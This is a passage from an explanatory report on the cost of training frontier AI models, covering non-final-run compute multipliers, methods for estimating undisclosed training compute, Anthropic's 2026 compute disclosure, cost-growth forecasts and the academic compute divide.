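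Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add the third quarter, when its compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Dina (2026) also gives the 58% share in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, so these costs rose from about $5.6 billion, an increase of more than three-quarters in three months. The amount of computing Anthropic got for the money grew by less, because about $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went on short-term commitments, which, according to the filing, cost significantly more than the same computing under multi-year contracts.

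Other large numbers in the accounts have even less to do with the cost of a model, and dividing them by the number of Claude models would not give a meaningful figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which include $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The $895 billion in spending commitments is mostly for future computing capacity, much of it in Anthropic's own dedicated infrastructure.

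The split of compute between research and serving customers also changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, but used a larger share for research in 2024. One year's split is therefore a poor basis for breaking down the next year's costs, even at the same company.

Company accounts are more useful for estimating an upper limit on staff costs. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Subtracting inference and the $4.1 billion for research compute leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that had gone to model development, it would have added only 71% to the cost of research compute. At Z.ai, research compute made up 58% of all spending in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced in *compute costs more than talent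 in ai* (2026). All its other expenses, including inference and sales, therefore equaled 72% of its spending on research compute.

### What to multiply a final-run estimate by

For a single model that uses mostly established methods, a planner should roughly double the cost of the final run to cover the other computing. The best available central estimate of the multiplier is 2.2, from Cottier and colleagues, but their range of 1.2 to 4 means the true cost could easily be about half or nearly twice the estimate. A team that reuses a tested recipe can plan near the bottom of the range, while one that expects to try several designs at large scale should plan near the top.

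A company that develops new methods and several models at once should expect to spend 4 to 10 times as much on research compute as on its final runs. This range comes from three companies, and MiniMax's ratio could be as low as 2, so ratios outside the range are possible. A planner who applies the range to each model and then adds a separate research budget would count the same experiments twice.

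If staff account for 29 to 49% of the total cost, the total is 1.4 to 2 times the computing cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ownership estimate of about $50 million rises to $110 million with other computing included, and to between $155 million and $215 million with staff. Using the full range for computing widens this to between $85 million and $390 million. Meta's actual cost could be outside even that range, since nobody has tested these ratios on a model of that size.

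A planner who knows the actual salaries should add them directly instead of estimating them with a ratio, especially for a small project. Five researchers at $100,000 each for a year add $500,000 to a project whose final run might cost $50,000, an amount that no ratio taken from a frontier company would predict.

A team with a fixed computing budget can use the same ratios to size its final run. If it has $10 million and plans a $10 million run, it has nothing left for experiments or a second attempt. If it budgets 2.2 times the cost of the final run, it can afford a final run of about $4.5 million, or just under $1 million at OpenAI's 2024 ratio.

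## Estimating models whose makers disclose little

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts, training tokens or chip-hours of their leading models, but outsiders still estimate how much compute the training took. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, one based on the model's size and the amount of training data, the other on the number of chips and the training time. The arithmetic is the same as for Llama 3.1 405B, but most of the inputs are guesses.

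### Chips and time, or size and data

The hardware method requires the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation. Suppose Meta had disclosed only that 16,000 H100s trained Llama 3.1 405B for about 80 days. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the group's model database, gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation for large runs. At that utilisation, the run would have used between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This range includes the estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens.

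For closed models, estimators often take the number of chips from press reports about a data centre. The number of chips a company owns doesn't show whether one run used all of them, or for how long, so an estimator who assumes full use will tend to overestimate. The number format can matter even more. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a 2020 network that generates images, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. The V100 is about eight times slower with 32-bit numbers, so if OpenAI used those, the total at the same utilisation would be about 10²¹.

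Analysts can estimate chip-hours from a disclosed training cost. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, spent on H100s that cost $2 an hour and ran at 40% utilisation, the run took between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from parameters and data when it has enough information, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. But when a developer publishes neither number, estimators often guess the size and then assume a standard ratio of tokens to parameters, k. The 6ND rule becomes

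$$C \approx 6kN^2$$

so a model that is really half the guessed size took a quarter of the guessed compute. The ratio is just as uncertain. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter would have underestimated Qwen3-8B by a factor of 225, so outside estimates can also be far too low.

### Prices, speed and total chip supply

One way to guess a model's size is from what its developer charges. Processing one input token takes about 2N operations, where N is the active parameter count. If c is the developer's cost per input token, F the chip's peak speed, u the utilisation and r the cost of one chip-second, then

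$$N \approx \frac{c\,F\,u}{2r}$$

Suppose a company charges $5 per million input tokens and a tenth of that pays for chips. On H100s that cost $2 an hour and run at 40% utilisation, the formula gives about 180 billion active parameters. If chips take a fifth of the price, the estimate doubles to 360 billion, and at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, estimated training compute quadruples. Outsiders rarely know the margin that precisely. A company may also price a model below cost to win customers, or far above cost because no competitor offers anything as good.

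The speed at which a model generates text gives a rough ceiling on its size, because the chips have to read the parameters they use from memory on every pass. Eight H100s together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If they generate 50 tokens a second for one user, with one token per pass, they can read at most 540 billion bytes per token, or 540 billion parameters at one byte each. An outsider has to guess how many chips share the work. Many services also speed up generation by drafting several tokens with little compute, then having the large model check them in a single pass. If each pass yielded three accepted tokens, the ceiling would be three times higher.

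Another approach is to start with all the chips a developer has and assume what share of them a single run used and for how long. Epoch AI's data on chip users gives estimates for five leading developers, with a 90% range for each. Worldwide chip sales are less useful, because those companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

The share of compute used for one training run is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 would rent about 3.6 billion H100-hours at October's price of $2.74. At 40% utilisation, those hours would provide about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The company's accounts don't show whether one training run used closer to a tenth of these operations, which would be 5 × 10²⁶, or a hundredth, which would be 5 × 10²⁵.

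The assumption is riskier when spending grows fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, so its annual rate of spending had risen about 90-fold by late 2026. An estimator who assumed that its largest training runs had grown in proportion would greatly overestimate their size if most of the extra chips went to experiments and serving customers.

### Test scores

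Outsiders can test any model that is on sale, so benchmark scores are available even when everything else is secret. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to find the compute that matches the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. It checks this estimate by leaving out some of the scores, and combines it with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

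The method assumes that a model with undisclosed training compute turned compute into capability about as efficiently as the known models. Epoch AI therefore compared the leading models of 2024 only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. If a closed developer has better methods than the companies that publish their compute totals, its models will score higher for the same compute and the estimates will be too high.

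Reinforcement learning causes further trouble. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, gives scores for several OpenAI models on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, along with OpenAI's own figures for their pre-training loss:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
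| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss and may well share a base model, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. An analyst using fitted curves would attribute that whole gain to extra compute, as much as a larger pre-training run would add. The analyst would also rank GPT-4.5 below o3, although GPT-4.5's much lower loss suggests a larger or better pre-training run.

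Epoch AI also advises leaving score-based estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores. These estimates already assume such a relationship, so the study's results would partly reflect that assumption.

### How Epoch AI records its estimates

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,200 systems dating back to 1950. If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure. Otherwise it makes an estimate and explains it in a note. The total includes the compute used to train any pre-trained component, while fine-tuning has its own column. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some developers count the pair as one and so report half as many. Epoch AI does not adjust for number format, so two runs of 10²⁶ operations look identical in the database even if one used 8-bit arithmetic and needed half the chip time.

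Each entry has one of three labels, and each label stands for a 90% range:

| Label | Range around the recorded value | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | Developer reports the details, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Developer names the chip and the time but not the number format |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Estimator has only plausible ranges for chips and duration |

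GPT-4 is in the Speculative group because Epoch AI had to work from second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. If an entry in that group is listed at 10²⁶ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Denain and Wu's assumptions imply a cost of $260 million per 10²⁶ operations, so training such a model could cost anywhere between about $8 million and $8 billion.

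The label describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. A Speculative entry may therefore have a fairly reliable compute figure beside a wild guess about its data, and readers have to check the note to find out. In some charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, question marks flag Speculative models. People often omit these warnings when they copy a number into an article or policy paper.

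### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that outsiders tended to overestimate, and that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Kaplan attributed this mainly to fast algorithmic progress, and added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

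Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and didn't name the ones below 10²⁶. "Most" is a count of releases, and several releases can share one pre-training run. If a base model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations led to five releases, and another trained with 5 × 10²⁶ led to two, most releases would be below 10²⁶ even though most of the pre-training compute went into the larger run.

The company also didn't fully explain its counting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include post-training. It remains unclear whether they also include generating synthetic data, or training a larger model whose outputs then taught a smaller one (distillation). Epoch AI notes that these activities can take significant compute and that regulators' counting rules often omit them. Suppose a developer trains a large model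 with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, never releases it, and uses it to teach a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The released model's total is either 5 × 10²⁵ or 5.5 × 10²⁶, depending on the rule, and only the larger total would exceed a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

Kaplan published Anthropic's pre-training losses alongside the statement, but the losses don't supply the missing totals. The loss fell from 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心. More compute, better data or better methods could each have caused the drop. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can calibrate Anthropic's curve against OpenAI's.

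### One estimate before and after

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Replying to backslashN's post, Nesov revised the guess as follows:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
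| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60 to 70% | about 40% |
| Training hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The 6ND rule gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations for the earlier figures and 7.3 × 10²⁵ for the revised ones. Halving the tokens per parameter lowers the estimate by a factor of two, and the smaller model lowers it by another factor of 2.1.

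Nesov changed the utilisation to match the cost of serving the model, as estimated from Anthropic's prices and outside claims about its profit margin. A smaller model would be cheaper to serve, so Nesov had to assume lower utilisation to arrive at the same cost. Halving the earlier model size would have required utilisation of about 30%, which Nesov apparently found too low, and the revised figures are a compromise.

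The number format affects the cost of training more than it affects the number of operations. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so Nesov's revision, which moves from 8-bit to 16-bit, cuts the operations about fourfold but the chips needed only by half. If the revised figures are right, a budget based on the earlier ones would have been double the correct amount, and cutting that budget in proportion to the operations would give half the correct amount.

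But Anthropic's statement can't confirm the new figures, because Nesov had several assumptions to adjust and only one upper limit to fit. A model with 370 billion active parameters and the unchanged ratio of 120 tokens for each would also take just under 10²⁶ operations. It also isn't certain that the limit applies to Opus 4. Nesov thinks it probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably Opus 5.5 may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

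The same changes lowered Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large pre-training run from 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. Anthropic disclosed nothing about the size of that run. Estimators reuse their assumptions from one model to the next, so one mistake can bias a series of estimates in the same direction.

### What the disclosure implies for other estimates

A fourfold error would fall outside Epoch AI's Confident range but inside its other two. By that standard, Nesov's first guess was respectable for a model with so little public information. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because Anthropic said the estimates were typically too high. If the central estimates were sound, about half the true values would be higher than estimated. When nearly all of them are lower, estimators should reduce the central estimate as well as widen the range.

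That is a reason to correct estimates for Claude, but only weak evidence about other companies. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI may have used more compute to make up for less efficient methods, or spread its chips over fewer experiments, and Anthropic's totals contain no information about either. Estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 use published parameter and token counts, so Anthropic's disclosure gives no reason to change them.

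Still, some errors could affect estimates for many closed models. An estimator who assigns too many of a company's chips to a single run, or infers compute from scores by comparison with less efficient models, will probably do the same for OpenAI and Google. Lowering those estimates somewhat would be reasonable, but dividing them all by four would assume that one company's unnamed models represent the whole industry.

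### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers have commercial reasons to keep these figures private. Rivals can compare a model's total training compute with its scores to judge how efficient its developer's methods are. Parameter and token counts reveal still more, including design choices that a competitor could copy without paying for the experiments behind them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged a similar drawback when publishing the company's loss figures in November 2026. He wrote that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

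Security is another argument for secrecy, because a government or covert project can learn from a low total that it may need fewer chips than it thought. backslashN feared that Anthropic's figures undermined proposals for international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might not need a large cluster. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. But the weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes the figures, and the people designing such an agreement need to know about it at least as much as those who might evade the agreement.

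Published data also lets outsiders notice things they would otherwise miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022 to 2025. With compute totals for the same models, they could have begun to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

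A developer could publish the total compute used to train each model, rounded to the nearest factor of two, along with its counting rules. This would answer most of the questions above while keeping parameters, data and architecture private. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to 机器之心. Those evaluators could check the totals against internal records, which would be useful even if the companies showed the exact numbers only to regulators.

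## Forecasting the cost of future training runs

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They selected the 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release, out of 276 notable models from October 2015 to the end of 2023. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' costs, counting hardware depreciation and electricity.

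Most other ways of calculating the growth rate give a similar result. Using rental prices, costs grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rate hardly changes if the calculation includes the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raises the rate to about 3.0-fold a year. The costs of individual models vary widely around the trend line, which explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so the most expensive run of a given year can be well above or below it.

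### The projection of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues projected forward from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and had an estimated training cost of $40 million. The start of 2027 is 3.8 years later, so

$$40 \times 2.4^{3.8} \approx 1{,}100 \text{ million dollars}$$

They therefore expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by then. The ends of their interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion.

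Public estimates have so far stayed near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. Epoch got the same median whether it used rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour or depreciation plus the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74, the same chip-hours would cost about $660 million. The $490 million estimate is above the trend, which gives about $310 million for July 2025.

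A year later, the highest known cost of a training run was below the trend. Using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, Poleg finds that the cost of a frontier run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 after inflation, or about twofold a year. This suggests that no later model in the data cost much more than Grok 4, though the data may be missing a more expensive run because the developers of the newest models disclose so little. Some prominent models were much cheaper than the record. According to a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, about what GPT-4 cost two years earlier. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, according to the note, which Willison (2025) reproduces.

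The first billion-dollar run may come in 2027. In the replies to backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, now delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The run would cost $1.5 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation, or $3.9 billion under Denain and Wu's assumptions. But Nesov had just cut the guess by a factor of four, and another such cut would bring the lower cost estimate below $400 million.

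### Why Epoch AI now gives a faster doubling time

Costs that grow 2.4-fold a year double every 9.5 months. Epoch AI's website gave a doubling time of nine months in October 2024, as a summary shows in the discussion started by cheptsov, in *Notable AI Models*. The headline on Epoch AI's data page now gives eight months, as does the page by Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*. That is equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year, but the text below the headline still gives 2.4.

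Neither page explains the change. Epoch AI may have changed which models it counts, since the eight-month doubling time matches the original paper's estimate without TPUs, or newer, more expensive models may have raised the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has since put growth at 3.5-fold a year, a doubling time of under seven months. Forecasters should therefore check which models and years a growth rate covers before using it.

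### What makes runs more expensive

The cost of a run depends on three quantities:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per dollar} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5-fold a year as the growth rate for operations per run. Chips get about 1.38 times better per dollar each year, but Cottier and colleagues point out that this rate is for 32-bit arithmetic. Developers have also moved to shorter number formats, which Epoch AI counts as an eightfold improvement over ten years, or 1.23-fold a year. If utilisation stays the same, costs should grow by

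$$\frac{4}{1.38 \times 1.23} \approx 2.4 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{5}{1.38 \times 1.23} \approx 2.9$$

times a year, which covers both the original estimate and the newer headline. Shorter formats can't provide this help forever. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 16 and often to 8, and only a few more halvings are possible. Without further gains of this kind, the same growth in operations would raise costs 2.9 to 3.6-fold a year.

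A change in utilisation has a one-off effect on cost. If utilisation falls from 40% to 20%, cost doubles and then grows at the old rate unless utilisation keeps falling.

Run length doesn't appear in the formula because a longer run on the same chips performs more operations. It does affect how many chips a developer has to buy. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training time of 1.2-fold a year, which implies about twofold annual growth in the purchase cost of the hardware. Their direct estimate is 2.5-fold, and they attribute the difference to the two calculations covering different models.

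### A three-year projection

If the most expensive run today costs $500 million, roughly the estimate for Grok 4, and that cost grows by a factor of g each year, the most expensive run in t years will cost 500 × gᵗ million dollars.

| Annual growth | Basis | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | Record run since GPT-4 | $4.0 billion |
| 2.4-fold | Cottier and colleagues | $6.9 billion |
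| 2.8-fold | Doubling every eight months | $11 billion |
| 3.5-fold | Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* | $21 billion |

Forecasts based on the published growth rates differ fivefold. Even a 10% higher growth rate, 2.64 instead of 2.4, raises the three-year forecast by a third. An error in the starting cost changes the forecasts by the same proportion, so if today's most expensive run actually costs $1 billion, every figure in the last column doubles.

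### How fast better methods cut the compute needed

While the largest runs grow, the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls about sixfold a year. They first put models and benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

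$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the gain from more compute and b represents the quality of the methods. Compute and methods usually improve together, which makes them hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated k within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

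$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The record rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods account for a little over half of that rise. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to about 4.5 times more compute each year, in line with Epoch AI's growth rate for operations.

The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only twelve models. The original Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. The estimated gain also depends on the choice of models for measuring b, because a developer can set a capability record with mediocre methods and a very large training run. Following the models with the highest b, rather than the record-setting ones, gives a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of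 3 to 40.

Other estimates are lower. Ho and others earlier found a gain of about threefold a year, but they measured how well models predict text, which leaves out gains from post-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

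That figure leaves out reinforcement learning and anything that companies keep secret. It may also be wrong for large runs, because a method's benefit can depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. Small experiments would miss most of that gain. By contrast, Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones. Ho and colleagues assumed the same yearly gain at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption.

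Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the price of using models, so its fall also reflects cheaper inference and competition between sellers, and applying the same rate to a training budget would be a mistake.

Efficiency gains could also speed up as AI systems do more of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets an outside investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI has already doubled the company's pace of progress. Anthropic itself said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. If methods improved twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, because two years of progress would happen in one.

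### A more expensive frontier and cheaper copies

Frontier costs can rise even as last year's capabilities get cheaper, because developers spend the savings, and more, on larger runs. The next table again starts with a $500 million run. It assumes that each year frontier costs grow 2.4-fold, chip performance per dollar grows 1.38-fold, and better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability either threefold or sixfold.

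| Years from now | Frontier run | Today's capability, threefold gain | Today's capability, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $1.2 billion | $121 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $2.9 billion | $29 million | $7.3 million |
| 3 | $6.9 billion | $7.0 million | $0.9 million |

The threefold column is close to the Center for a New American Security's estimate that total cost falls fourfold a year. The last column is probably too optimistic by the third year, partly because a single yearly rate may not hold from a frontier run down to one costing $900,000. A newcomer also has to know the better methods, and frontier companies publish few of theirs. Chip rental prices rose during 2026, so the assumed gain from cheaper hardware can fail to appear for a year or more at a time.

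Nesov's guesses about Claude give a more modest example. If training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new pre-training methods in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, an equally strong model would now take about 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic could train that model or use the original amount of compute to train a stronger one.

### What could slow the growth

#### Power

The power needed to train a frontier model grew 2.2-fold a year, according to Cottier and colleagues. Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, and the trend reaches one gigawatt in 2028. The largest American power plants have a capacity of 3 to 7 gigawatts, so a single site of that size is possible, but two more years of the trend would raise the power requirement to nearly 5 gigawatts. Training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, an average draw of about 140 megawatts if it took three months.

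A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the construction cost spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year, or $2.1 billion for a three-month run. At that rate, a $10 billion run would use nearly 5 gigawatts for three months.

#### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of operations per training run has been growing faster, at 4 to 5-fold a year. Leading developers can outpace supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production once they hold most of the chips. If supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that buys 10% of new computing power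 and quadruples its purchases each year would need 41% after three years and all of it after five.

If supply then limited growth in operations per run to 2.5-fold a year, the formula above would give cost growth of only 1.5 to 1.8-fold. Actual growth would probably be higher, because companies competing for scarce chips would push up their price.

#### Capital

Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds that cash, the companies have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors. In August, however, Epoch AI concluded in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors will probably tolerate the spending for as long as revenue keeps up, so financing could suddenly become an obstacle if sales disappoint.

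A government could pay for a training run that investors would not. Epoch AI estimated that a national AI project could produce a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, based on a comparison with US spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

#### Run length

Longer runs let a developer perform more operations without buying more chips, but beyond some point it does better by waiting. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r. If it starts T years before that date and can't adopt improvements along the way, the value of its compute is proportional to

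$$T e^{-rT}$$

which is highest when T = 1/r. With chips improving 1.38-fold and methods sixfold a year, r is 2.1 and the best length is just under six months. With a threefold gain from methods it is about eight and a half months. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B's 80 days, growth of 1.2-fold a year would reach the six-month limit in roughly four years. After that, more operations would have to come from more or faster chips.

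#### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers can now make a model much more capable without a larger pre-training run. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. If developers keep finding such gains, the cost of pre-training may grow more slowly than it has in the past.

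The total cost of a run could still rise, because each operation costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, pre-training with 10²⁶ operations costs about $260 million. If half of those operations went to reinforcement learning, the run would cost between $430 million and $1 billion, depending on which of their two utilisation ranges applies. A forecast based only on the number of operations would not include this increase.

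Compute for reinforcement learning also can't keep growing faster than compute for the rest of training. When reinforcement learning uses 4% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds about a third to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger.

Serving customers also takes chips, and developers who expect heavy use have a reason to train a model of a given size for longer. Patel and Han write that frontier models now train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data, partly because reinforcement learning also requires so much inference.

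#### Voluntary limits

Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by six weeks in late November 2026, citing concerns about AI systems improving themselves. Costs grow 2.4-fold a year, or about 11% in six weeks, so one such delay barely affects the trend. A limit agreed between companies could have a larger effect, but might not reduce total spending. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that a cap on pre-training alone could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier post-training.

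### Earlier forecasts of $10 billion and $100 billion runs

According to Cottier and colleagues, Dario Amodei predicted in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. In another interview that summer, he suggested that models costing $10 billion or even $100 billion could arrive in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

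On the available evidence, the prediction for 2024 was too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs that year, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. The $10 billion prediction was further off. Grok 4's estimated cost is about a twentieth of that amount, and Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its computing in the first half of 2026. If a run costs $500 million in late 2026 and costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a run would cost $10 billion in 2030.

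A $100 billion run by the end of 2027 now looks out of reach. At the data-centre costs above, a three-month run of that size would need about 47 gigawatts of power and $1.8 trillion of construction, while Epoch AI puts the industry's total yearly capital spending at close to $1 trillion. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they will reach $100 billion around the start of 2033.

These forecasts are closer to the cost of buying the hardware than to the cost of a training run. If hardware cost 20 times as much as the run, as it did for GPT-4, the chips and servers for a $490 million run would cost nearly $10 billion. A single one-gigawatt data centre already costs almost four times that.

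Others erred in the other direction, underestimating how much developers would be able to spend. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported experts' warnings that developers might soon be unable to afford the most advanced models. Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute then grew about 90-fold between 2023 and late 2026, much faster than the cost of the largest training runs.

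## Who can afford to train large models

Academic groups produced about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers produced 81%. The paper looked at about 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter by training compute for its time.

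The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone made 87, and universities alone made one. This count covers notable models of every size, so the two sets of figures don't form one series.

Cost is probably one of several reasons for the change. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at major AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. The paper attributed the growing gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing, which it called the "compute divide". Besiroglu and colleagues add that universities employ few engineers who can run large clusters, and that academics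 may be less interested in making small improvements to a well-explored method.

In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents said that a lack of talent limited their choice of projects than said that computing did. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. But people tend to choose projects that suit the hardware they have, so a survey like this can miss projects that nobody proposes because they would cost too much.

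### What academics have to work with

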